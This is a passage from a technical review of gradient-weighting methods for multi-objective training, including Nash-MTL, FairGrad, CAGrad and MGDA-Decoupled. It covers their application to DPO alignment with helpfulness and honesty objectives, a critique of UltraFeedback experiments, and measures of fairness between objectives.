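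A practical flaw of Nash-MTL is that its update $d$ does not get shorter as the model approaches Pareto stationarity, so a constant learning rate will keep overshooting. The squared length of the update is $\|d\|^2 = \sum_i \alpha_i (g_i \cdot d) = K$, the number of objectives. Hu and colleagues left the original version out of one experiment because it was too unstable, and training became much smoother when they rescaled the weights to add up to one.

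### Alpha-fairness

Engineers who share out capacity on communication networks face a similar choice between total throughput and the slowest user. Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, apply their standard formula, alpha-fairness, to gradients. Their method, FairGrad, chooses the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i \frac{(g_i \cdot d)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \qquad \text{subject to } g_i \cdot d \ge 0$$

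The solution is again a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights $w_i = (g_i \cdot d)^{-\alpha}$. If one objective gains twice as much as another, it gets half the weight at $\alpha = 1$ and a quarter at $\alpha = 2$.

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the sum of logarithms, so the rule is Nash-MTL's. At $\alpha = 2$, it minimises $\sum_i 1/(g_i \cdot d)$. On a network, $1/x$ is the time needed to send a unit-sized file at rate $x$, so this setting minimises total delay. In training, it minimises the total time the objectives would need to lower their losses by one unit each at their current rates. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the smallest gain matters and the rule becomes MGDA's.

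At the other end, $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain sum of the gradients only if that sum doesn't harm any objective. In the example, the sum would raise the honesty loss, so the constraint forbids it. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, FairGrad's direction instead approaches $(0.8, 0.6)$, which improves helpfulness as much as possible without raising the honesty loss, but doesn't improve honesty.

The value of $\alpha$ also determines how rescaling a loss affects the update direction. Multiplying the helpfulness loss by ten multiplies its term in the sum by $10^{1-\alpha}$. This favors helpfulness when $\alpha < 1$, disfavors it when $\alpha > 1$, and leaves the direction unchanged when $\alpha = 1$.

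### Rules that stay close to the average

Liu and colleagues' method, CAGrad, also raises the smallest gain, but only among directions close to the average gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to } \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

At $c = 0$, CAGrad's update is the plain average, and as $c$ grows it approaches MGDA's. For $c$ below 1, CAGrad still converges to a stationary point of the average loss, while MGDA can stop anywhere on the Pareto front. But CAGrad can still harm an objective. In the example, the honesty loss rises when $c$ is below 0.32.

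*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) proposes UPGrad, which changes each gradient just enough to stop it conflicting with any other and then averages the results. UPGrad is designed to keep each gradient's influence proportional to its length. An older method, DualProj, averages the gradients first and then makes the smallest correction that leaves no objective worse off.

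IMTL-G instead requires the update to have an equal projection onto every gradient, as *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2022) describes. A step of length 1 improves an objective most when it follows that objective's own gradient, and the gain then equals the gradient's length. Equal projections therefore give each objective the same share of the best gain it could get alone. With two objectives, IMTL-G's update has the same direction as Nash-MTL's. With three or more, requiring equality can rule out an update that is better for some objectives and worse for none, and Navon and colleagues note that IMTL-G satisfies all of Nash's conditions except Pareto optimality. Hu and colleagues also constructed three gradients for which IMTL-G's update raises all three losses, because making the weights add up to one reverses the update's direction.

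The table applies these rules to the example. All steps have length 1.

| Rule | Direction | Helpfulness gain | Honesty gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.95, 0.32) | 2.85 | −0.32 |
| DualProj | (0.80, 0.60) | 2.40 | 0 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.67, 0.74) | 2.01 | 0.19 |
| UPGrad | (0.65, 0.76) | 1.95 | 0.22 |
| Nash-MTL and IMTL-G | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| FairGrad, $\alpha = 2$ | (0.34, 0.94) | 1.01 | 0.55 |
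| MGDA | (0.22, 0.98) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

### The power-mean framework

Hu and colleagues show that several of these rules maximise the same expression:

$$\max_d\ \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m (g_i \cdot d)^p \Big)^{1/p} - \tfrac12 \|d\|^2, \qquad p \le 1$$

The first term is the power mean of the $m$ gains, and $p$ corresponds to $1 - \alpha$. At $p = 1$ the mean is the ordinary average, which gives the equally weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0, the mean becomes the geometric mean, which gives Nash-MTL. FairGrad with $\alpha = 2$ corresponds to $p = -1$, and MGDA corresponds to the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity.

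They prove that all of these rules approach Pareto stationarity at the same rate. The core of the argument is short. Suppose an update is a weighted average of the gradients, $d = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, and raises no loss, so that $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$ for every objective. Let $F$ be the sum of the losses. Since no $\lambda_i$ is larger than 1,

$$\|d\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(g_i \cdot d)\ \le\ \sum_i g_i \cdot d = \nabla F \cdot d$$

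If the gradient of $F$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, a step with learning rate $1/L$ then lowers $F$ by at least $\|d\|^2/2L$. $F$ cannot fall below zero, so the updates cannot all stay long. After $T$ steps, at least one of them has satisfied

$$\|d\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2L\,F(\theta_0)}{T}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model. The shortest weighted average of the gradients is no longer than $d$, so it obeys the same bound. Four times as many steps halve the bound, and Hu and colleagues note that this rate is in general the best possible even for a single objective. A second theorem covers rules such as the plain average that sometimes harm an objective.

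The result holds without assuming that the gradients are linearly independent until training reaches a Pareto stationary point, which Navon et al. and Ban and Ji both needed to assume. However, it assumes exact gradients, and real training estimates them from small batches. It also gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, since all of them get the same guarantee. Even a model that has finished learning one objective and neglected the rest is already Pareto stationary.

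### Benchmark results

Early comparisons measured how much worse a shared network did than a separate network trained for each task. The table gives Ban and Ji's figures for the molecule dataset QM9 and for CelebA (40 facial attributes), averaged over three runs. Lower is better.

| Method | QM9 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 177.6% | 4.2% |
| Random weights | 203.8% | 1.5% |
| Sum of the logarithms of the losses | 77.8% | 7.2% |
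| MGDA | 120.5% | 14.9% |
| CAGrad | 112.8% | 2.5% |
| IMTL-G | 77.2% | 0.8% |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0% | 2.8% |
| FAMO | 58.5% | 1.2% |
| FairGrad | 57.9% | 0.4% |

Most of the improvement on QM9 seems to come from removing the effect of the units, as with FAMO. On CelebA, drawing the weights at random did better than Nash-MTL. FairGrad leads FAMO by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

Nash-MTL's best results came from other tests in the 2022 paper. On NYUv2, its shared network was 4.0% better on average than separate networks, while one trained with equal weights was 5.6% worse. On ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary joint training and 90% for separate models. It took 5.6 times as long as ordinary joint training. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps removed nearly all the extra time but lowered the success rate to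 87%. On street scenes with two tasks, Nash-MTL amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them, and this rule beat nearly every other method in the comparison.

Newer results are less favourable. Hu and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict who has a high income, and added two objectives that penalised differences in error rates between groups. DualProj reached 79.0% accuracy, with gaps of 54.0 and 6.2 points. MGDA reached 75.7%, with gaps of 61.0 and 7.6, and the rescaled Nash-MTL reached 76.2%, with gaps of 59.0 and 7.1. The researchers ran these tests to check their theory, not to rank methods, but approaching Pareto stationarity evidently did not lead to a good trade-off. About three quarters of the people in this dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate as the MGDA and Nash-MTL models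 and would have no gaps.

Dehghanpour, Azimi-Abarghouyi and Brinton (2026), in *FedHV*, trained shared image classifiers on data spread across many clients. Their method, FedHV, sets task weights without comparing gradients. It gives each task a weight of $1/(r_i - f_i)$, where $f_i$ is the current loss and $r_i$ is a reference loss from a short preliminary run plus a margin. They compared FedHV with equal weighting, a version of MGDA, and another gradient-based method. FedHV had higher average accuracy than both gradient-based methods in five of six settings, and the highest accuracy on the worst task in four. Lu and Jiang's comparison is more relevant to language models, and in it neither MGDA nor Nash-MTL did well on both datasets.

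None of these comparisons shows whether the methods beat fixed weights that a developer has carefully tuned.

### What counts as an equal gain

If the helpfulness gradient in the example were $(1, 0)$, every rule in the table would choose the same direction, $(0.45, 0.89)$. When two gradients have equal length, any rule that treats the objectives symmetrically has to choose the direction midway between them. The rules therefore differ only in how much weight they give to a gradient's length, and each choice gives equal treatment a different meaning.

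| Rule | What it treats as fair |
|---|---|
| Plain average | A unit of improvement counts the same, whichever objective gets it |
| MGDA | Every active objective's loss falls by the same amount |
| IMTL-G | Every objective gets the same share of the best gain it could have alone |
| Nash-MTL | No alternative would raise the average percentage gain |
| FairGrad, $\alpha = 2$ | The total time to lower each loss by one unit is as short as possible |
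| UPGrad | Influence is proportional to gradient length, once conflicts are resolved |

Zhang and colleagues connect the first, second and fourth of these ideas with older positions in social choice. Maximising the average is utilitarian, maximising the smallest payoff is egalitarian, and proportional fairness is a compromise between them.

Which meaning is appropriate depends on why one gradient is longer. If the length only reflects the units of the loss, it should not count, which favours Nash-MTL. If both losses measure the same thing in the same units, such as the expected harm from the model's mistakes, a unit of one is worth a unit of the other. Scale invariance would then discard information the developer needs, so the plain average or MGDA would be easier to defend. Even when both are DPO losses, a fall of 0.1 in the honesty loss need not matter as much as the same fall in the helpfulness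 loss.

Equal gains at each step also preserve any initial gap between the losses. If two losses start at 2.0 and 0.4 and both stay active, MGDA lowers them by the same amount every time and the difference remains 1.6. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (Park, Vlaski and Hanzo, 2025) instead defines a model as fair if its final losses satisfy $r_1 \mathcal{L}_1 = \dots = r_K \mathcal{L}_K$, for weights $r_i$ that the developer sets in advance. If such a model is also weakly Pareto optimal, it has the lowest possible maximum weighted loss, because a model with a lower maximum would have to be better on every objective. This form of outcome fairness would require training to favour whichever objective has the highest weighted loss. FedHV lies between per-step fairness and outcome fairness. Its weights come from maximising the product of the distances $r_i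 - f_i$, where $r_i$ is now a reference value for the loss $f_i$. This applies Nash's rule to progress since the reference point instead of to a single step.

Splitting one objective into two raises its share of the total under equal weights, and it also raises its influence under most of these rules. Suppose honesty and truthfulness have the same gradient, $(1, 0)$, and helpfulness has $(0, 1)$. Under alpha-fairness, honesty and truthfulness each gain $2^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ times as much as helpfulness. This factor is 2 for the plain sum, 1.41 for Nash-MTL and 1.26 for FairGrad with $\alpha = 2$. It is 1 for MGDA, because adding a copy of a gradient does not change the shortest weighted average.

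## MGDA-Decoupled: an algorithm proposed against procedural unfairness

MGDA stalls when one gradient is nearly zero. Scaling every gradient to the same length avoids this, but it hides when an objective has almost converged. Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose MGDA-Decoupled as a remedy for procedural unfairness. It also takes the losses into account, giving an objective more weight when it seems far from its optimum. It works directly on DPO losses, without reward models or reinforcement learning.

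### How the algorithm chooses weights

At each training step, MGDA-Decoupled does the following:

1. It computes the loss $L_i$ and the gradient $g_i$ of every objective.
2. It divides each gradient by its loss.
3. It finds the weights that make the weighted average of these divided gradients as short as possible.
4. It applies those weights to the original, undivided gradients.

In symbols,

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \Big\| \sum_i w_i\, \frac{g_i}{L_i} \Big\|, \qquad d = \sum_i w_i^*\, g_i$$

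where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. With two objectives, the solution depends only on the ratios $\rho_i = L_i / \|g_i\|$ and on $c$, the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$w_1 = \frac{\rho_1\,(\rho_1 - c\,\rho_2)}{\rho_1^2 + \rho_2^2 - 2c\,\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

The algorithm clips the result between 0 and 1. If the gradients are at right angles and the ratios are 3 and 1, the weights are 90% and 10%. With more objectives, the algorithm finds the weights by repeated small adjustments, as Sener and Koltun's does. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the extra computation negligible for four objectives, although it grows with the square of the number of objectives.

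LibMTL's version of MGDA, adapted from code that Sener and Koltun released, already implemented part of this method. When it divides gradients by losses and works at the shared layer, it applies the resulting weights to the undivided gradients.

### Loss divided by gradient length

The ratio $\rho_i$ is meant as a proxy for the distance to an objective's optimum. If a loss kept falling at its current slope, a step of length $L_i/\|g_i\|$ would bring it to zero. For a quadratic loss $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance to the optimum, the gradient has length $hx$, so the ratio is $x/2$. The curvature $h$ and the units of the loss cancel. The ratio can therefore distinguish an objective whose gradient is short because it is near its optimum from one whose gradient is short because its curvature is low.

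The ratio is less accurate when a loss curves much more sharply in one direction than in another, as neural network losses usually do. Suppose a loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along its two parameters, which are 0.1 and 1 away from their best values, respectively. Half the distance to the optimum is 0.50, but the ratio is only 0.10 because the steep direction accounts for most of the gradient.

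### A test with two parameters

Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tried the method on their example with a gentle bowl and a steep circular valley, which share one optimum. The table gives the number of steps each method took to get within 0.01 of that optimum.

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA-Normalised (gradients scaled to equal length) | 319 |
| GroupDRO | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
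| Plain MGDA | Stalls |

The starting losses are almost equal, so dividing by them changes little at first. If the gradients were at right angles, both plain MGDA and MGDA-Decoupled would give the bowl more than 98% of the weight. The methods differ near the valley floor, where the valley's gradient becomes very short. Plain MGDA then puts almost all the weight on the valley and makes little progress along it. But the valley's loss shrinks with the square of the remaining distance, faster than its gradient. The ratio of its loss to its gradient's length therefore falls, and MGDA-Decoupled keeps most of the weight on the bowl.

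This demonstrates the mechanism well, but it is an easy case because one point minimizes both losses, so the method never has to trade one off against the other.

### An update that can raise a loss

MGDA-Decoupled is not guaranteed to find a shared descent direction, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues present it as a way of finding one. Plain MGDA finds such a direction because it applies its weights to the same gradients it used to choose them, whereas MGDA-Decoupled applies them to a different set.

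Suppose the helpfulness loss is 1 with gradient $(1, 0)$, and the honesty loss is 0.1 with gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The divided gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-6, 8)$. Their shortest weighted average puts a weight of 0.938 on helpfulness and 0.062 on honesty. Applied to the original gradients, these weights give

$$d = 0.938 \times (1, 0) + 0.062 \times (-0.6, 0.8) \approx (0.90,\ 0.05)$$

The inner product of $d$ with the honesty gradient is about −0.50. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step lowers the helpfulness loss from 1 to about 0.91 and raises the honesty loss from 0.10 to about 0.15. Plain MGDA would find a direction that improves both objectives. With gradients of this length and angle, the step raises the honesty loss whenever the helpfulness loss is more than about 1.5 times the honesty loss.

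This step trades objectives against each other, which a common descent direction was supposed to make unnecessary. That is true even if one could defend the step because honesty has nearly converged in the example and its weight will recover if its loss keeps rising.

A small change restores the guarantee. Dividing each weight by its objective's loss before the update gives

$$d' = \sum_i \frac{w_i^*}{L_i}\, g_i \approx (0.57,\ 0.50)$$

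With a learning rate of 0.1, both losses now fall by about 5.7%. This works in general because $g_i/L_i$ is the gradient of $\log L_i$. The changed method is plain MGDA applied to the logarithms of the losses, so MGDA's equal absolute gains become equal percentage gains for every objective with positive weight. FAMO is designed for the same goal and needs less computation.

The change also matters for objectives that do not conflict. In the earlier delay example, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the two ratios are equal at the start. MGDA-Decoupled therefore begins with equal weights, the same weights under which honesty still had 98% of its loss after one step. Dividing the weights by the losses, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.005 for honesty, would make honesty's weight 100 times as large as helpfulness's, the ratio required for both objectives to converge together.

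In practice, neither version's guarantee would hold exactly, because Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update separately and so changes the overall update's direction.

### Equal losses at the start

Every DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Dividing all the gradients by the same number doesn't change the weights, so MGDA-Decoupled begins as plain MGDA, with the same bias towards the objective with the shortest gradient. The correction starts when the losses diverge and is weak until they are well apart. For example, if one loss is still 0.69 and another has fallen to 0.62, with gradients of equal length at right angles, the weights are 55% and 45%.

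Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that the method suits DPO because all the losses share one formula, so a higher loss indicates an objective further from convergence. But the shape of the DPO loss makes the ratio a poor measure of that distance. The table shows the loss and the ratio for a single preference pair, with clean labels and with a random 20% of annotators' choices reversed. Here $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the preferred reply (the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss), and the gradient is taken with respect to $m$.

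| Margin $m$ | Loss, clean labels | Ratio, clean labels | Loss, 20% reversed | Ratio, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 35 |

With clean labels, the ratio hardly changes as the margin grows, and it never falls below 1, because the loss and its gradient shrink at nearly the same rate. An objective that the model has almost mastered therefore looks nearly as far from its optimum as one it has just started on. Real gradients average over many pairs and also depend on how strongly the parameters affect each margin, so the ratio will vary more in practice, but some of that variation will be unrelated to progress.

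### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, the ratio moves in the wrong direction. A theorem in *ROPO* (2024) gives the best preference probability that DPO can learn when annotators' choices are reversed at random with probability $\eta$:

$$P_\eta = P^* + (1 - 2P^*)\,\eta$$

Here $P^*$ is the true probability that one reply is better. If $P^* = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the best prediction is 80%, and the average loss cannot fall below 0.50. As the model approaches this minimum, its gradient goes to zero but its loss does not, so the ratio grows without limit.

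Suppose 20% of the honesty labels are reversed and the helpfulness labels are clean. Suppose also that both margins have reached 1.3, and that the gradients are equally sensitive to the parameters and at right angles. Honesty's loss is then within 0.001 of its minimum, yet honesty gets 99.9% of the weight. Because its gradient is close to zero, the update is very short and helpfulness almost stops improving. Label noise therefore brings back the stall that the method was designed to prevent. The effect would be milder in real training, where a gradient estimated from a small batch never gets that close to zero.

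Dividing the weights by the losses does not solve this problem. One remedy is to correct the losses themselves. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-, y^+)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rate of reversed labels and $\mathcal{L}(y^-, y^+)$ is the loss with the two replies swapped. On average, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so the part of the floor due to reversed labels disappears. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it coped better with noise than ordinary DPO.

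To combine it with MGDA-Decoupled, the developer would have to know or tune $\varepsilon$ separately for each objective. The corrected loss can also be negative. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a margin of 3, it is about −0.95 for a correctly labeled pair and 4.05 for a reversed one. A batch with few reversed pairs could therefore have a negative average loss, and dividing a gradient by that average would reverse the gradient's direction.

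Some methods for noisy data do the opposite of MGDA-Decoupled and reduce the weight of examples with high loss. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) warns that a high loss can also come from a clean but difficult comparison. A high loss alone cannot show whether an objective needs more training or has bad labels.

### Training on UltraFeedback

For the main experiments, Vári-Kakas and colleagues used the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 63,967 prompts, each with four replies from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Vári-Kakas and colleagues paired the replies according to each set of scores, which gave one preference dataset per objective.

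They then fine-tuned two small models already trained to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for one pass over the data. The language model GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned models' answers with reference answers, in random order, judging overall quality and then each objective separately.

The results are net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Before this training, Gemma's net win rate was about 14% and Qwen's was −64%. The table shows how many percentage points each method added. CDPO is another variant of DPO.

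| Method | Gemma, overall gain | Qwen, overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| GroupDRO | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Equal weights | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| CDPO | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 0.6 | 4.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled came first on both models. It also beat equal weights on every individual objective with both models, from which Vári-Kakas and colleagues conclude that it gets closer to the Pareto front. For Qwen, the gains by objective were:

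| Method | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 5.4 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| GroupDRO | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| CDPO | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Equal weights | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Only the two MGDA variants made statistically significant improvements in honesty. This is the best evidence here that gradient-based methods help an objective that would otherwise lag. The judge called about 23% of the honesty comparisons ties, against 2–7% for the other objectives, so smaller gains on honesty are not surprising.

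### Small margins

Training with equal weights produced most of Qwen's improvement. MGDA-Decoupled added 0.7 points overall and between 0.3 and 1.4 points on individual objectives. On Gemma it added a little over 1 point. The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, not with the other methods, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Winning on all four objectives is also weaker evidence than four independent wins would be, because the same judge scored the same answers each time.

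Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute the small gains to starting models that were already good. This is plausible for Gemma, but Qwen lost 81% of its comparisons, so it had plenty of room to improve. The training settings may have mattered more. The learning rate was a tenth of the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, and the KL penalty $\beta$ was 0.5 instead of 0.1. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that a large $\beta$ pulls every objective towards the same starting model, which reduces the conflict between their gradients.

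Those settings may also have kept the losses close together. If so, MGDA-Decoupled would have behaved much like plain MGDA throughout. The experiments with language models did not include a plain MGDA run, so their results cannot show whether dividing by the loss helped.

The judge's criteria also differed from those used to label the training data. Cui and colleagues defined honesty as knowing what one doesn't know and expressing uncertainty, but the judge, GPT-4o, had to decide which answer avoided lies and deception. For truthfulness, GPT-4 checked whether an answer was grounded in the instructions and in real-world knowledge, while GPT-4o judged whether answers "actively reveal the full truth of a matter", a criterion that could favour longer ones.

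The sample answers in the paper's appendix show that a model with a higher win rate can still make factual errors and contradict itself. When asked why people avoid saying "Macbeth" in a theatre, only the model trained with MGDA-Decoupled mentioned the superstition about bad luck. When asked whether the Lindbergh kidnapping was ever solved, the same model correctly named Bruno Hauptmann as the man convicted, but it got the years of the arrest and the verdict wrong and called the case both solved and one of America's most famous unsolved mysteries.

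### Objectives that mostly agree

UltraFeedback is a mild test of any method for conflicting objectives. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between UltraFeedback's scores for instruction following and one other objective, and the preferred reply differed in only 16% of comparisons. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) had trouble separating honesty from truthfulness in the same data, probably because they mean similar things. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) used UltraFeedback to test its method on objectives that do not compete.

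Agreement in the data does not guarantee that every objective will improve. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, every model trained on UltraFeedback became less truthful than its starting model, possibly because GPT-4's scores favour long replies. So a balancing method may have something to correct even on UltraFeedback, but the problem need not be a conflict between objectives.

Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness would be a harder test, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains on it. UltraFeedback cannot be used for this test because Cui and colleagues deliberately left out conversations about safety. Such a test is feasible without reward models, since Chen and colleagues evaluated their method on safety as well as summaries.

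The claim that MGDA-Decoupled helps minority objectives is also untested, because the experiments include no such objective. All four datasets come from the same prompts and replies, so no objective had to rely on a small dataset of its own, and no group of annotators was outvoted.

Final win rates also don't directly measure procedural fairness, and whether they look fairer with MGDA-Decoupled than with equal weights depends on the standard used. On Qwen, the smallest gain for any objective was 1.5 points with MGDA-Decoupled and 0.7 with equal weights, which favours MGDA-Decoupled. But the gap between the largest and smallest gains was also wider with MGDA-Decoupled, at 3.9 points compared with 3.3. MGDA-Normalised did best by both standards, with a smallest gain of 2.6 points and a gap of 2.1.

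## Measuring fairness between objectives

The smallest gain and the gap between gains measure the result and need only the final scores. Measures of the process use records of the training run, such as losses, gradients and weights. A claim of procedural unfairness needs both kinds of measure, because a fair procedure can produce unequal scores, and an unfair one can neglect an objective for most of a run and still end with equal scores. Neither the equal-say score nor EDiff provides a process measure for objectives, because the equal-say score needs agents with favourite actions and EDiff compares people.

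### Measures of the result

Let $x_i$ be the final score on objective $i$, where higher is better, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average over all $K$ objectives. Let $x_i^0$ be the starting model's score, and let $b_i$ be the score of a separate model trained on that objective alone.

| Measure | Formula | Fairest value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst objective | $\min_i x_i$ | As high as possible |
| Best–worst gap | $\max_i x_i - \min_i x_i$ | 0 |
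| Variance | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$ | 0 |
| Jain's index | $\frac{(\sum_i x_i)^2}{K \sum_i x_i^2}$ | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | $\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lvert x_i - x_j \rvert}{2K \sum_i x_i}$ | 0 |
| Average change against single-objective models | $\frac{100}{K}\sum_i \frac{x_i - b_i}{b_i}$ | None; it measures overall cost |
| Share of single-objective gain retained | $\frac{x_i - x_i^0}{b_i - x_i^0}$ | Equal across objectives, and high |

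Most of these measures are established in other fields. Engineers have used Jain's index since 1984 to check how evenly a network shares its capacity, and economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. The average change is standard in multi-task learning, where researchers usually flip its sign so that a positive number means the shared network is worse. The share retained has no standard form.

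Raising every score by the same amount changes Jain's index but not the gap or the variance. Gains of 1 and 3 give an index of 0.80. Adding 10 to each raises it to 0.99, although the gap is still 2. The index can be written as $J = 1/(1 + \mathrm{Var}/\bar{x}^2)$, so it measures spread relative to the average. The Gini coefficient behaves similarly. Jain's index also assumes that no score is negative, and it equals 1, its maximum, if training makes every objective 5 points worse.

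None of the measures of spread can distinguish a model that does equally well on every objective from one that does equally badly. For example, a model that learned nothing has a gain of zero on every objective, so the gap between objectives is also zero. These measures are only useful alongside the worst objective's score or the average.

### Finding a common scale

A developer who subtracts an honesty score from a helpfulness score assumes that a point on one is comparable to a point on the other. This may not be true even when both scores are percentages. When Vári-Kakas and colleagues evaluated Gemma, the judge called about 47% of the honesty comparisons ties, against 3% for instruction following. A model that won every other comparison would therefore have a net win rate of about 53% on honesty and 97% on instruction following, so one point is a larger share of the possible gain on honesty.

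The average change removes units by dividing each score by its baseline, but it can hide which tasks got worse. In Ban and Ji's results for CityScapes, a network trained with equal weights was 22.6% worse on average than separate networks. It labelled objects slightly better, by 1.6% and 0.4% on the two scores for that task, but its depth errors were 24% and 68% larger.

The size of a percentage change also depends on whether a paper reports accuracy or error. The same network raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 93.16% to 93.49%, which increases accuracy by 0.4% but reduces the error rate by 4.8%.

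Averaging over all scores also gives more weight to tasks with more scores. On NYUv2, Ban and Ji report two scores for labelling objects, two for depth and five for the direction of surfaces. Averaged over all nine, the network with equal weights was 5.6% worse than separate networks. If we average within each task first, the network was 2.5% better at labelling, 18.6% better at depth and 18.5% worse at surfaces, which averages to 0.9% better. This is the same problem as splitting an objective in two, but it affects evaluation instead of training.

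Ban and Ji also report the mean rank, which is a method's average position when the methods are ranked on each score. Ranks can be averaged without a common scale, but they don't reflect the size of the differences, so the two measures can order methods differently. On CityScapes, uncertainty weighting, an older method, was 5.9% worse than separate networks and Nash-MTL was 6.8% worse, but Nash-MTL had the better mean rank, at 3.25 against 6.75.

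### Choosing a baseline

An objective's measured gain depends on the baseline. Comparing with the starting model shows which objectives benefited from training. Comparing with models trained separately on each objective shows which objectives lost by sharing parameters, and comparing with a model trained with equal weights on all objectives shows which ones a new method helps or hurts.

In Lu and Jiang's experiments on MATH-500, joint training with equal weights raised both accuracy and clarity far above the starting model's scores. But it achieved only 66% of the accuracy gain from single-objective training (0.339 out of 0.515), compared with 105% of the clarity gain.

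Neither comparison works for conciseness, because every answer scores 1 before the first training step, when there is no average length to beat. Joint training shortened the average answer from 989 tokens to 113, yet the score fell from 1 to 0.969. The share retained is undefined, because the score could not rise above 1 and the formula therefore divides by zero. Token count would be a more useful measure here than the reward.

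Separate models are also an awkward baseline when nobody would want to use them. Lu and Jiang's conciseness-only model gives two-token answers, so a jointly trained model can be less concise without being unfair to that objective. A badly trained separate model causes the opposite problem by making joint training look fairer than it is.

### A worked comparison

The table shows how much three methods raised Gemma's net win rates over the starting model, in percentage points, followed by five measures calculated from those gains.

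| | MGDA-Decoupled | Equal weights | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Helpfulness | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Truthfulness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Smallest gain** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Best–worst gap** | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| **Variance** | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| **Jain's index** | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

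MGDA-Decoupled looks fairest by Jain's index, the Gini coefficient and the smallest gain, while GroupDRO looks fairest by the gap and the variance. The rankings differ because MGDA-Decoupled's gains are more spread out in absolute terms but less spread out relative to their average, which is larger than GroupDRO's (1.25 points against 0.78).

GroupDRO loses its advantage when the baseline is equal weights instead of the starting model. MGDA-Decoupled's gains then range from 0.3 to 0.7, a gap of 0.4, while GroupDRO's range from −0.6 to 1.1, a gap of 1.7.

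It also disappears if the score leaves out ties and measures the share of the remaining comparisons that the model wins. GroupDRO's gain on honesty then counts for more, because it comes from about half as many comparisons. GroupDRO's gap is 1.1 points, and MGDA-Decoupled's is 0.5.

Most of these differences are within the noise. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested 20 gains on Gemma (five methods on four objectives) and found three significant: MGDA-Decoupled's on instruction following and helpfulness, and GroupDRO's on honesty. On helpfulness, a gain of 1.7 points was significant and a gain of 1.4 was not, which suggests a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. If four objectives had equal true gains and independent errors of that size, the measured gap would average about 1.6 points. All three gaps in the table are smaller than that, so they are not evidence that any method treated the objectives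 unequally.

Testing each gain separately does not show whether one method is fairer than another. A better approach would be to resample the prompts many times, recalculate the smallest gain and the gap for both methods each time, and count how often the methods change order. This requires no further training, but it only accounts for chance in the choice of prompts. Measuring differences between training runs requires training each method more than once.

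### Unequal sacrifice between decision-makers

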